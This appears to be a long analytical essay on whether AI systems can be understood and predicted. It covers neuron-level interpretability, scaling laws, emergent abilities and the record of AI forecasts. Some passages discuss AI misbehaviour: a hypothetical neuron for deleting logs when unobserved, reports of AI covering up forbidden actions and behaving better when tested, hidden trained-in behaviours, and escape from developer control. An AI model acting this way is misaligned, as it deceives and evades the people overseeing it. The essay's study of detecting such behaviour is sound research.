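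Cammarata concludes that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them, and argues that each neuron they understand will make the next one easier to understand. The last step of the argument, which Cammarata labels highly speculative, is that this may be most of what interpretability needs and that success might come in the near term.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

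News reports compare the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023, but the two figures are based on different models, units and standards for success. Hindustan Times reports a more useful comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and examined 500 randomly chosen neurons.

| Audit | Model and sample | Standard for success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons | A description predicts the neuron's activations well | About 1.7% |
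| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, neuron poles | The pole has one main job, often with related offshoots | About 90% |

GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. Sampling error explains little of the rise, since the standard error for a sample of 500 is about two percentage points.

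The change of standard could matter a lot. The 2023 measure required a description to account for roughly half the variation in a neuron's activations. Cammarata describes a neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for the steam engines of the era. Suppose its activation in the test passages is 3 on the 1% of words about the Titanic, 1 on another 30% of words and 0 on the rest. The description "the Titanic" then accounts for only 26% of the variation, so the neuron would fail the 2023 test, even though most people would agree that it has one main function.

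Cammarata says the share of neurons with one job depends on how far down into the weak activations an auditor looks and on what counts as one thing. Looking only at strong activations in small samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. Cammarata advises readers to treat any single score as a rough guide, and says the essay includes one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

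### Replies and follow-up studies

Some reactions were ecstatic. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were calmer. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. Yudkowsky answered with a parable instead of accepting the conclusions. Mowshowitz considered the essay an important advance but didn't think it meant anyone would solve interpretability soon. He also thought Yudkowsky had become slightly less pessimistic about AI.

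In November, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. To test sparsity, they kept only the strongest activations for each word and set the others to zero. The model they used sends each word to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When they kept only 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 8%, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

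Bushnaq's warning about small changes in error applies here too. Suppose error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05, roughly what early research on scaling laws found. The 2.9% rise in error when Tigges and colleagues removed weak activations would then be equivalent to training the model with only about 56% of the computation. That loss is too large to ignore, but it is far smaller than the one Bushnaq estimated for sparse autoencoders.

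inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it needed for each word was about twenty times higher. Someone trying to explain one word of its output would have twenty times as many parts to consider, however clear each part was.

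Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, an investor in Goodfire, also found neurons more readable than earlier work had suggested. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron pushed the model towards the word "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the author of a Gospel and one about a password-cracking tool. The tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

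### From labels to combinations

The final aim was always to understand the whole model, not just individual neurons. In 2024, Anthropic's Olah said that a year earlier superposition had seemed the most important open problem, followed by how to get from understandable pieces to understanding the whole. If Cammarata is right, superposition was a smaller problem than it looked, but the second problem remains. Nanda noted that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

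Suppose one neuron in an AI agent has an activation of 1 when somebody is watching, and another has an activation of 1 when the agent has a chance to delete a log. Both labels are accurate and neither is alarming, since a well-behaved agent needs to represent both facts. A neuron in a later layer combines them:

activation = max(0, delete − watched)

The later neuron outputs 1 when the agent could delete the log unobserved and 0 in the other three cases. The danger is in how it combines the first two neurons, which their labels don't describe. Labelling the later neuron would expose the rule, but only if the researchers' examples included an unobserved chance to delete a log. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one of the original reasons for this research was to anticipate how models would behave in situations outside their training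 data. Labels based on ordinary text may be least reliable in those situations.

Researchers cannot check every combination of neurons. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs and nearly five quadrillion groups of three. Most of these groups do nothing interesting, but nobody knows in advance which ones matter, and the work on circuit discovery showed that finding the smallest group responsible for a behaviour can be intractable. A behaviour may also depend on many small contributions. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the mechanism was readable even though it was spread out. It might be harder to read in a model trained to hide something.

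Small labelling errors also add up. If a behaviour depends on 50 neurons and each label has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is only about 0.5%. Cammarata would answer that the errors are not independent. The essay compares a network to a crossword, where each answer constrains those that cross it, so a wrong label should clash with its neighbours. This seems plausible for mechanisms that a model uses constantly, but it helps less with one that operates once in a million conversations, because researchers have few chances to notice the clash. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for tornadoes. That second use is harmless, but rare uses matter most to someone looking for a hidden trigger.

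The 2–4% of poles that Cammarata does not yet understand could matter for the same reason. In a model with a million poles, that would be 20,000 to 40,000 poles, and the neuron in the example above needed only one.

Neurons can still help investigators who lack a complete map. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through extra training. In one case study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who tested only the models' answers could easily have missed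 this.

### Not yet or not ever

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it too had changed its priorities. The team had aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were progressing well. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

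This change of aim and DeepMind's earlier one are stronger evidence that full understanding will not come soon than that it is impossible, because much of Lindsey's case is about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more of what it does. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. A team with problems like these would have good reason to postpone a long project even if it expected the project to succeed.

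At an event in October 2024, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, said he expected researchers to find interesting clues about what happens inside neural networks but doubted, for fundamental reasons, that anyone would ever fully interpret it, according to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah raising the possibility that much of what networks contain is "effectively unobservable dark matter".

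Superposition was once a good candidate for such a fundamental reason, but work in 2026 has weakened the case for it considerably. Size is a better candidate. Describing each of a million neurons in 20 words would take 20 million words, which one person could read in about eight months of full-time work. But each neuron interacts with thousands of others, and a description of every interaction would be about as large as the network itself. Unless most interactions follow a few simple patterns, no one person will ever understand a complete explanation of a frontier model, however good the tools become. People don't understand large companies or ecosystems completely either, but they can still answer many questions about them.

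Researchers have become much better at answering questions that require explaining only a small part of a model, such as whether it noticed a particular test. Showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism requires explaining all of it, including the parts that almost never operate. Bengio's pessimism is most convincing about this second task, which also matters most before an irreversible decision.

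Bengio hoped instead for AI that reaches its answers through steps people can interpret. Retraining InceptionV1 with a few design changes made an unreadable layer readable, which gives that hope some support. Engineers developed those changes only to make networks learn better, and nobody yet knows how much more readable a frontier model would become if its developers designed it for readability.

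## What a theory of deep learning can and cannot predict

Interpretability researchers study a network after it has been trained. A theory of deep learning would predict what training will produce from the network's design, data and learning rule. Developers could then know some things about a frontier model before training it. Simon and colleagues make the fullest case that researchers will find such a theory, and that much of today's ignorance is therefore temporary.

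### Learning mechanics

Training is hard to understand because billions of weights change at once and influence one another. Physicists had a similar problem with gases, which contain too many molecules to track individually. They solved it by finding quantities, such as pressure and temperature, that follow simple laws whatever each molecule is doing. Simon and colleagues think neural networks have quantities like these, and offer five kinds of evidence.

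Theorists can calculate exactly how some simplified networks learn. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that such a network, if it starts from suitable weights, learns the strongest pattern in its data first, then the next strongest, and so on, and they gave a formula for when it learns each one. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

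Theorists can answer some questions more easily by imagining a network with infinitely many neurons in each layer. This led them to distinguish "lazy" networks, whose internal representations barely change during training, from "rich" ones, which learn new representations of their input. Small networks can also be lazy or rich. In one experiment, researchers trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons had to change a great deal, and they lined up with the other network's three. When they multiplied it by 30, tiny changes in the weights had large effects on the output, so the neurons hardly moved even though the error fell.

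Researchers have also found simple laws by experiment. Picture the network's error as a valley, where s measures how sharply the sides curve and η is the step size. Each training step multiplies the network's distance from the bottom by

1 − ηs

If s is greater than 2/η, this number is below −1, so every step overshoots the bottom and lands further from it than it started. With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when each step uses all the data, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Nobody had designed networks to do this, and later work explained much of why it happens.

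The most useful theoretical result so far is a method for adjusting the settings that developers choose before training, such as the step size, to a network's width. The best values normally change as a network grows, and searching for them at full size is very expensive. With this method, developers can tune a small network and reuse the results on a large one.

Different networks often behave alike, which would help a theory of one apply to others. Image generators with different designs produced nearly identical pictures when researchers started them from the same random noise.

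All this is good evidence that a theory of training is possible, but some critics doubt that a theory of such simple networks can ever extend to language models. Simon and colleagues agree that this will take a long time, but argue that theories of individual parts are useful in the meantime. Critics also object that a theory of weights is too detailed to capture the high-level behaviour people care about. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers should study AI at several levels. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They also accept that they need a theory of the structure of data.

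Simon and colleagues argue that people will need a theory of deep learning they can follow, unless they are willing to let AI systems police themselves. This is their stronger reply to the view that there is no point in trying to understand AI because it will understand itself before we do. They also consider it unlikely that AI will suddenly work out the theory on its own, but that looks less certain after Claude's unaided work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

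### The analogy with steam engines

Learning mechanics would ideally give AI developers the kind of result that thermodynamics gave engineers. Steam engines had pumped water out of mines for about a century before thermodynamics began to explain them. The theory showed engineers a limit they could not have found by tinkering. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and releases it at T₂ can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of that heat into work. With a boiler at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300, the limit is one third, whatever the engine's design.

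The analogy has weaknesses. Thermodynamics can describe an engine without reference to what it pumps, but a network's behaviour depends heavily on the content of its training data. Gas molecules are also interchangeable, while each neuron in a network has learned something different, and one neuron may matter a great deal.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that scientists in mature fields can usually tell at which level to look for an explanation, such as atoms or cells. In deep learning, it is often unclear whether to attribute a behaviour to neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data. Nguyen also suggests that some of what networks compute may have no short description that people could understand. Even so, Nguyen says that scaling laws and the theory of very wide networks both predict well beyond the cases they came from.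 Both describe the overall course or result of training, so the analogy may hold for training but not for much of what a trained model does.

### A scaling law, worked through

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models in 2022 and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. L is the model's loss, or average error. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A/Nᵅ is the extra error due to the model's limited size, and B/Dᵝ is the extra error due to limited data. Both shrink towards zero as models and datasets grow. E is the error that would remain however large they became, because even a perfect predictor cannot always guess the next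 word.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues were wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues' software stopped before it found the best fit, and they then rounded the results too much. Justifying margins of error as narrow as theirs would have required about 600,000 training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

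These constants give a prediction for Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions. It has 70 billion weights, and they trained it on about 1.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658
= 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

A loss of 1.974 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger takes about 100 times the computation and lowers the predicted loss to 1.886, which corresponds to a probability of about 15%. At the floor, the probability would be 16%.

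The original constants, even before rounding, give a loss of 1.921 for Chinchilla. The corrected formula gives a slightly higher loss, and by that formula a developer would need about ten times Chinchilla's computation to reach 1.921. A small error in a scaling law can therefore lead a developer to greatly underestimate the cost of training a model.

Even a correct method leaves a lot of room for error, because quite different curves can fit the same data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs. For each set, they found curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's curve, and extended them to 300 times the largest run's computation. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss. This spread arose partly because the standard method had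 not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

This uncertainty can be reduced. Larger training runs would narrow the range, and Mlodozeniec and Frei's algorithm calculates its width. More careful small experiments also help. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that scaling laws hold for models with as few as 4 million weights, which train in under an hour on one processor. Other researchers had missed this because small models are very sensitive to their settings. Lourie and colleagues could not see the law when they tried 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but it was accurate when they tried 256. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extend the curve to much larger models.

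### From average error to abilities

A model can gain an ability while its average loss barely changes. Suppose one token in a thousand in the test data is the answer to a sum. If a model learns arithmetic and its loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.5, its average loss falls by only 0.0025. The standard error of E, the irreducible loss in the corrected Chinchilla formula, is 0.03, twelve times as large.

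Loss does carry information about abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody can predict what those abilities will be. The same-data condition matters, since *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in how well they perform tasks.

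In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that on tasks requiring these abilities, models perform no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then suddenly do much better. If dangerous abilities arrived like this, tests on smaller models would give no warning.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be an artifact of how researchers score the models. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves fewer than one problem in a thousand. At 90% it solves 12%, and at 99% it solves 82%. If accuracy on each step improves steadily, a graph of problems solved will stay flat and then rise sharply. On this view, researchers could anticipate the ability by measuring accuracy on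 each step.

Changing how models are scored doesn't always remove the jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability models gave to the correct answers on two multiple-choice exams. This measure has no pass mark, yet it improved sharply once the models' loss fell below a certain level.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that accommodates both sides. They repeated training many times, changing only the random seed, which sets things such as the starting weights. In one experiment they made 80 copies of a small language model, reset the last layers of each at random, and retrained the copies on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into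 two groups, one that had learned to answer in the required format and one that had not. Above 20%, all 80 had learned it. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a score without a pass mark. In similar experiments with models of different sizes, the chance that a training run would succeed changed gradually.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mechanism for some of these jumps. When a language model predicts the next word, a process called attention determines which earlier words it draws on. The paper studied models of five sizes, with ten random seeds for each. On a task that involved repeating a sequence, all ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, while some of the smaller ones never did. The ability appeared abruptly when the model learned which earlier words to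 attend to, and this happened at a different point in training for each seed. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump gave it most of the ability early. The tasks were simple and the largest model had only 410 million weights, so it is uncertain how far this applies to frontier models.

An ability can look gradual across many models and still appear suddenly in each one. The share of children who can walk rises smoothly with age, although each child takes a first step on a particular day. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of thousands of public models by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, possibly for this reason. Even with a perfect theory of how likely a model is to acquire an ability, a company that trains one frontier model would not know whether that model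 will acquire it. This matters more for abilities at the edge of what a model can learn than for easy ones, which large models acquire reliably.

### Forecasting scores before training

Evidence on how well researchers can forecast a model's score on a particular task looks contradictory. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On others, performance jumped, got worse, or showed no trend. Small changes in set-up, such as the number of answer choices, may alter the pattern.

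Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predicted scores on twelve popular benchmarks directly from the amount of computation, with an average error of two percentage points. However, their largest models used at most 6.7 times as much computation as the models used to fit the predictions, and they excluded results close to chance. They showed that scores are predictable over modest increases in computation once a model has begun to succeed, but left open the harder problem of predicting when it will begin.

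van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made progress on that problem by giving small models help. In the simplest version, a model sees part of a worked solution before it answers. Models that score near zero alone then begin to get some answers right, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints get longer. More help has much the same effect as a larger model, so the researchers can fit one curve to both and read off the score of a large model with no help.

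On a set of school mathematics problems, a forecast based on giving small models hints came within three points of the 25.9% scored by a model trained with 1,000 times more computation than any of them. The ordinary method's forecast was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This comparison may slightly overstate the improvement because it leaves out cases in which even the smallest models scored above zero without hints, which give ordinary forecasts more data to use.

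This is strong evidence that some of the unpredictability of abilities came from poor methods, as Lourie, Hu and Cho had thought possible. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope that safety teams will use such forecasts to anticipate dangerous abilities. A team has to think of the ability, write problems that test it and usually supply correct solutions, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has imagined.

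### Computational irreducibility

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,500, at once. Computationally irreducible processes have no such shortcut, as Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, explains in Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024). In *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, he concludes that no set of principles could ever be enough to constrain AI systems the way people want, because irreducible processes will always have unexpected consequences.

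Wolfram also accepts that irreducible systems contain pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts work, and *Can AI Solve Science?* applies this point to scientific prediction. Scaling laws are one such shortcut, because they predict the result of a training run without anyone running it. We cannot tell from the general idea of irreducibility how many more shortcuts deep learning has, so we cannot conclude from it that a theory will fail.

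People can sometimes constrain a process even if it is irreducible. In the chaotic rule described earlier, each number is the square of the previous one minus 1.9, and nobody can forecast the sequence far ahead from an imperfect measurement. But a sequence that starts between −1.9 and 1.71 never leaves that range, because the square of any number in it lies between 0 and 3.61. This short proof covers every future step, including those nobody can predict. Wolfram is right that a list of principles will not anticipate everything an AI system does, but irreducibility, like Rice's theorem, still allows guarantees about particular systems and particular limits.

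### Sensitivity to small differences

Chaos limits prediction even when the rules are known and easy to run. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the standard formula for how far ahead a forecast can reach:

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/Cε)

Here ε is the initial error, δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant that depends on the system.

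Suppose a developer simulates an AI agent's negotiation with a supplier in advance. The simulation initially differs from reality by one part in a million, and the difference doubles with every message, so λ is ln 2. After 10 messages, the difference is about one part in a thousand. If C is 1 and the forecast becomes useless when the difference reaches 1, the horizon is ln(1,000,000)/ln 2, or about 20 messages. A simulation 1,000 times more accurate would extend the horizon to only about 30 messages. More research would help, but each extra message requires halving the initial error.

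Ganguly suggests that language models may drift similarly over long chains of reasoning, but calls this an illustration, not an empirical finding. There are reasons to expect less extreme drift. If a model always chooses the most likely word and gives one word a probability of 90%, a tiny numerical error will not change its choice, so the error disappears. If two words are almost tied, the same error can change the choice and the text that follows. Agents that pursue a goal also correct for disturbances, as the driver in Yudkowsky's example would after a wrong turn. The final price in a negotiation might therefore be fairly predictable even if the steps leading to it are not.

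### Averages, tendencies and rare events

Whether a theory of deep learning would make AI safer depends on what safety requires us to predict. Averages are the easiest to predict, and forecasts of them help developers plan budgets and choose designs. A regulator could also use forecasts of average ability to decide which future models need closer scrutiny.

For many harms, people need to know a tendency, such as how often an agent hides its mistakes. A company can cope with a chatbot that gives bad advice in one conversation in a thousand if it knows the rate and can compensate customers. Developers might eventually forecast such rates from smaller models, as van Adrichem and colleagues forecast test scores. The rates would be harder to forecast than test scores, which measure a model's ability, because they depend on how the model tends to use that ability. A larger model may also behave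 better in a test only because it can detect that it is being tested.

Rare failures are harder to predict than typical behavior, just as a theory that predicts a boiler's pressure can't identify which boiler has a hidden crack. If a model holds a billion conversations a day and one in ten million goes badly wrong, there are 100 failures a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, a developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the tests.

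A single failure may be enough to cause irreversible harm, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control. Developers need good reason to think such a failure is impossible or extremely unlikely, but they do not have to predict when it would happen. Simon and colleagues deliberately favour accurate predictions of the average case over guarantees about the worst case, so learning mechanics is unlikely to provide that assurance directly.

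A theory of deep learning might still help indirectly. Interpretability researchers often assume that the mechanism behind a behaviour is in a small part of the network, and Simon and colleagues hope that theory will establish when this is true. Investigators searching for a hidden trigger would then know how much of the network they had to examine.

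## Whether forecasts of AI progress are getting better

Even a complete theory of training would not tell us when AI will reach a given level of ability, because that also depends on ideas nobody has had yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1957 that this makes history unpredictable:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it.
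3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The second step resembles Yampolskiy's proof and has a similar limit. Both rule out forecasting the content of a discovery, but AI forecasts are mostly about how fast AI will progress and when it will reach milestones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) reports that the computation required to match a 2012 image-recognition network has fallen by a factor of about three each year, largely through many small improvements. Someone could have extrapolated that trend without knowing any of the improvements in advance. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under particular conditions.

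Even if forecasters knew the average rate of AI discoveries, how precisely they could predict the arrival of advanced AI would depend on how many discoveries it still needs. Suppose it needs one breakthrough, which could come at any moment and takes five years on average. A forecaster who knew that rate exactly would still have to give an 80% range of about 0.5 to 11.5 years, with a 10% chance that the breakthrough comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later. Now suppose advanced AI needs 25 small advances, one after another, which take a fifth of a year each on average. The expected total is still five years, but the 80% range shrinks to between 3.8 and 6.3 years, because quick advances tend to offset slow ones.

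Popper's argument is therefore strongest if advanced AI needs one big new idea. The timing of such ideas is hard to predict, even for the person about to have them. In September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem the same morning he found the idea that completed it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the question of whether existing methods are enough among the main reasons experts disagree about dates.

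### What improvement would look like

If uncertainty about AI progress is shrinking, experts should disagree less, and their forecast ranges should get narrower while still containing the outcome as often as they claim. Their errors should also get smaller when they forecast the same length of time ahead, such as one year. The length of time has to stay the same because forecasts for 2030 will improve as 2030 approaches.

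Narrower ranges alone don't show that forecasts are getting better. Suppose the outcome falls inside a forecaster's 80% ranges 80% of the time, and the errors follow a bell curve. If the forecaster halves the width of every range without learning anything new, only about 48% of outcomes will fall inside them. *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* (Carlini, 2025) describes a real case in which readers gave 90% ranges for how well AI would do in a programming contest. They could have answered "0 to 100", but their ranges were so narrow that at most half of them could be right, whatever the result.

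Statisticians can penalise both vagueness and error with an interval score. For an 80% range it is

score = width + 10 × (distance from the range to the outcome)

where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the range, and a lower score is better. Suppose one person forecasts that a test score will be between 30 and 70, and another that it will be between 45 and 55. If the result is 52, they score 40 and 10, so the narrow range wins. If the result is 60, the first still scores 40, but the second scores 10 + 50 = 60.

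Agreement among experts can also mislead. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from their own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them. If the experts came to agree completely but each stayed as uncertain as before, the standard deviation of their pooled forecast would fall by only about 29%. They might also all be wrong in the same way, because forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

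Nobody can yet check the accuracy of the most important forecasts, which are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), because by most definitions AGI has not arrived. AGI is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Evidence about whether forecasts are getting better has to come from questions that are settled sooner, and a forecaster who is good at those may still be bad at predicting AGI.

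### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the most recent comparison of AI forecasts with actual progress. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months took between six and 18 months.

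| Question | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
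| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The six misses in the same direction were not independent mistakes. AI progress sped up after 2024, and forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that choice alone could make most of the forecasts in the table wrong. Todd also failed to appreciate that, on a steady trend, a test score takes about as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since. This suggests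 that some of the uncertainty could be reduced, although Todd chose the questions and scored the answers.

Another group did better at forecasting AI test scores. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* covers 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. They predicted how AI would score on several benchmarks, or standard tests, at the end of 2025.

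| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Their forecasts on these four were off by about 10 percentage points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been off by about 30. They clearly knew something about the next year's AI, but less about its effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

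Hanania draws a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, arguing that predictions of rapid improvement have come true but predictions of economic upheaval have not yet. But many forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, so it would be unfair to count the lack of upheaval against them.

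Earlier records show no steady reduction in errors. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded six years later that their forecasts had been about right overall. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. By 2025 most forecasters were expecting slower progress than occurred, so correcting for the earlier bias would have made their forecasts worse. These studies used different questions and forecasters, so they cannot rule out some improvement.

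The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes an example of forecasters agreeing without being accurate. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported a model that could complete tasks of three hours and six minutes. AI had made most of the predicted gain within three weeks, with more than seven months of the year left.

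### Have the ranges narrowed?

Forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner than they did a few years ago. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date was 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median date for general AI on Metaculus moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

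A forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next year should name it now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters were slow to use what they already knew, although new evidence can point the same way several times by chance.

The gap between the dates experts give for a 50% and a 90% chance of advanced AI has changed much less than the dates themselves. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, a gap of 25 to 35 years. In the 2023 survey, the median answers to a similar question were 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance, a gap of 30 years. The two surveys used different definitions and samples, but they show no sign that experts became more certain.

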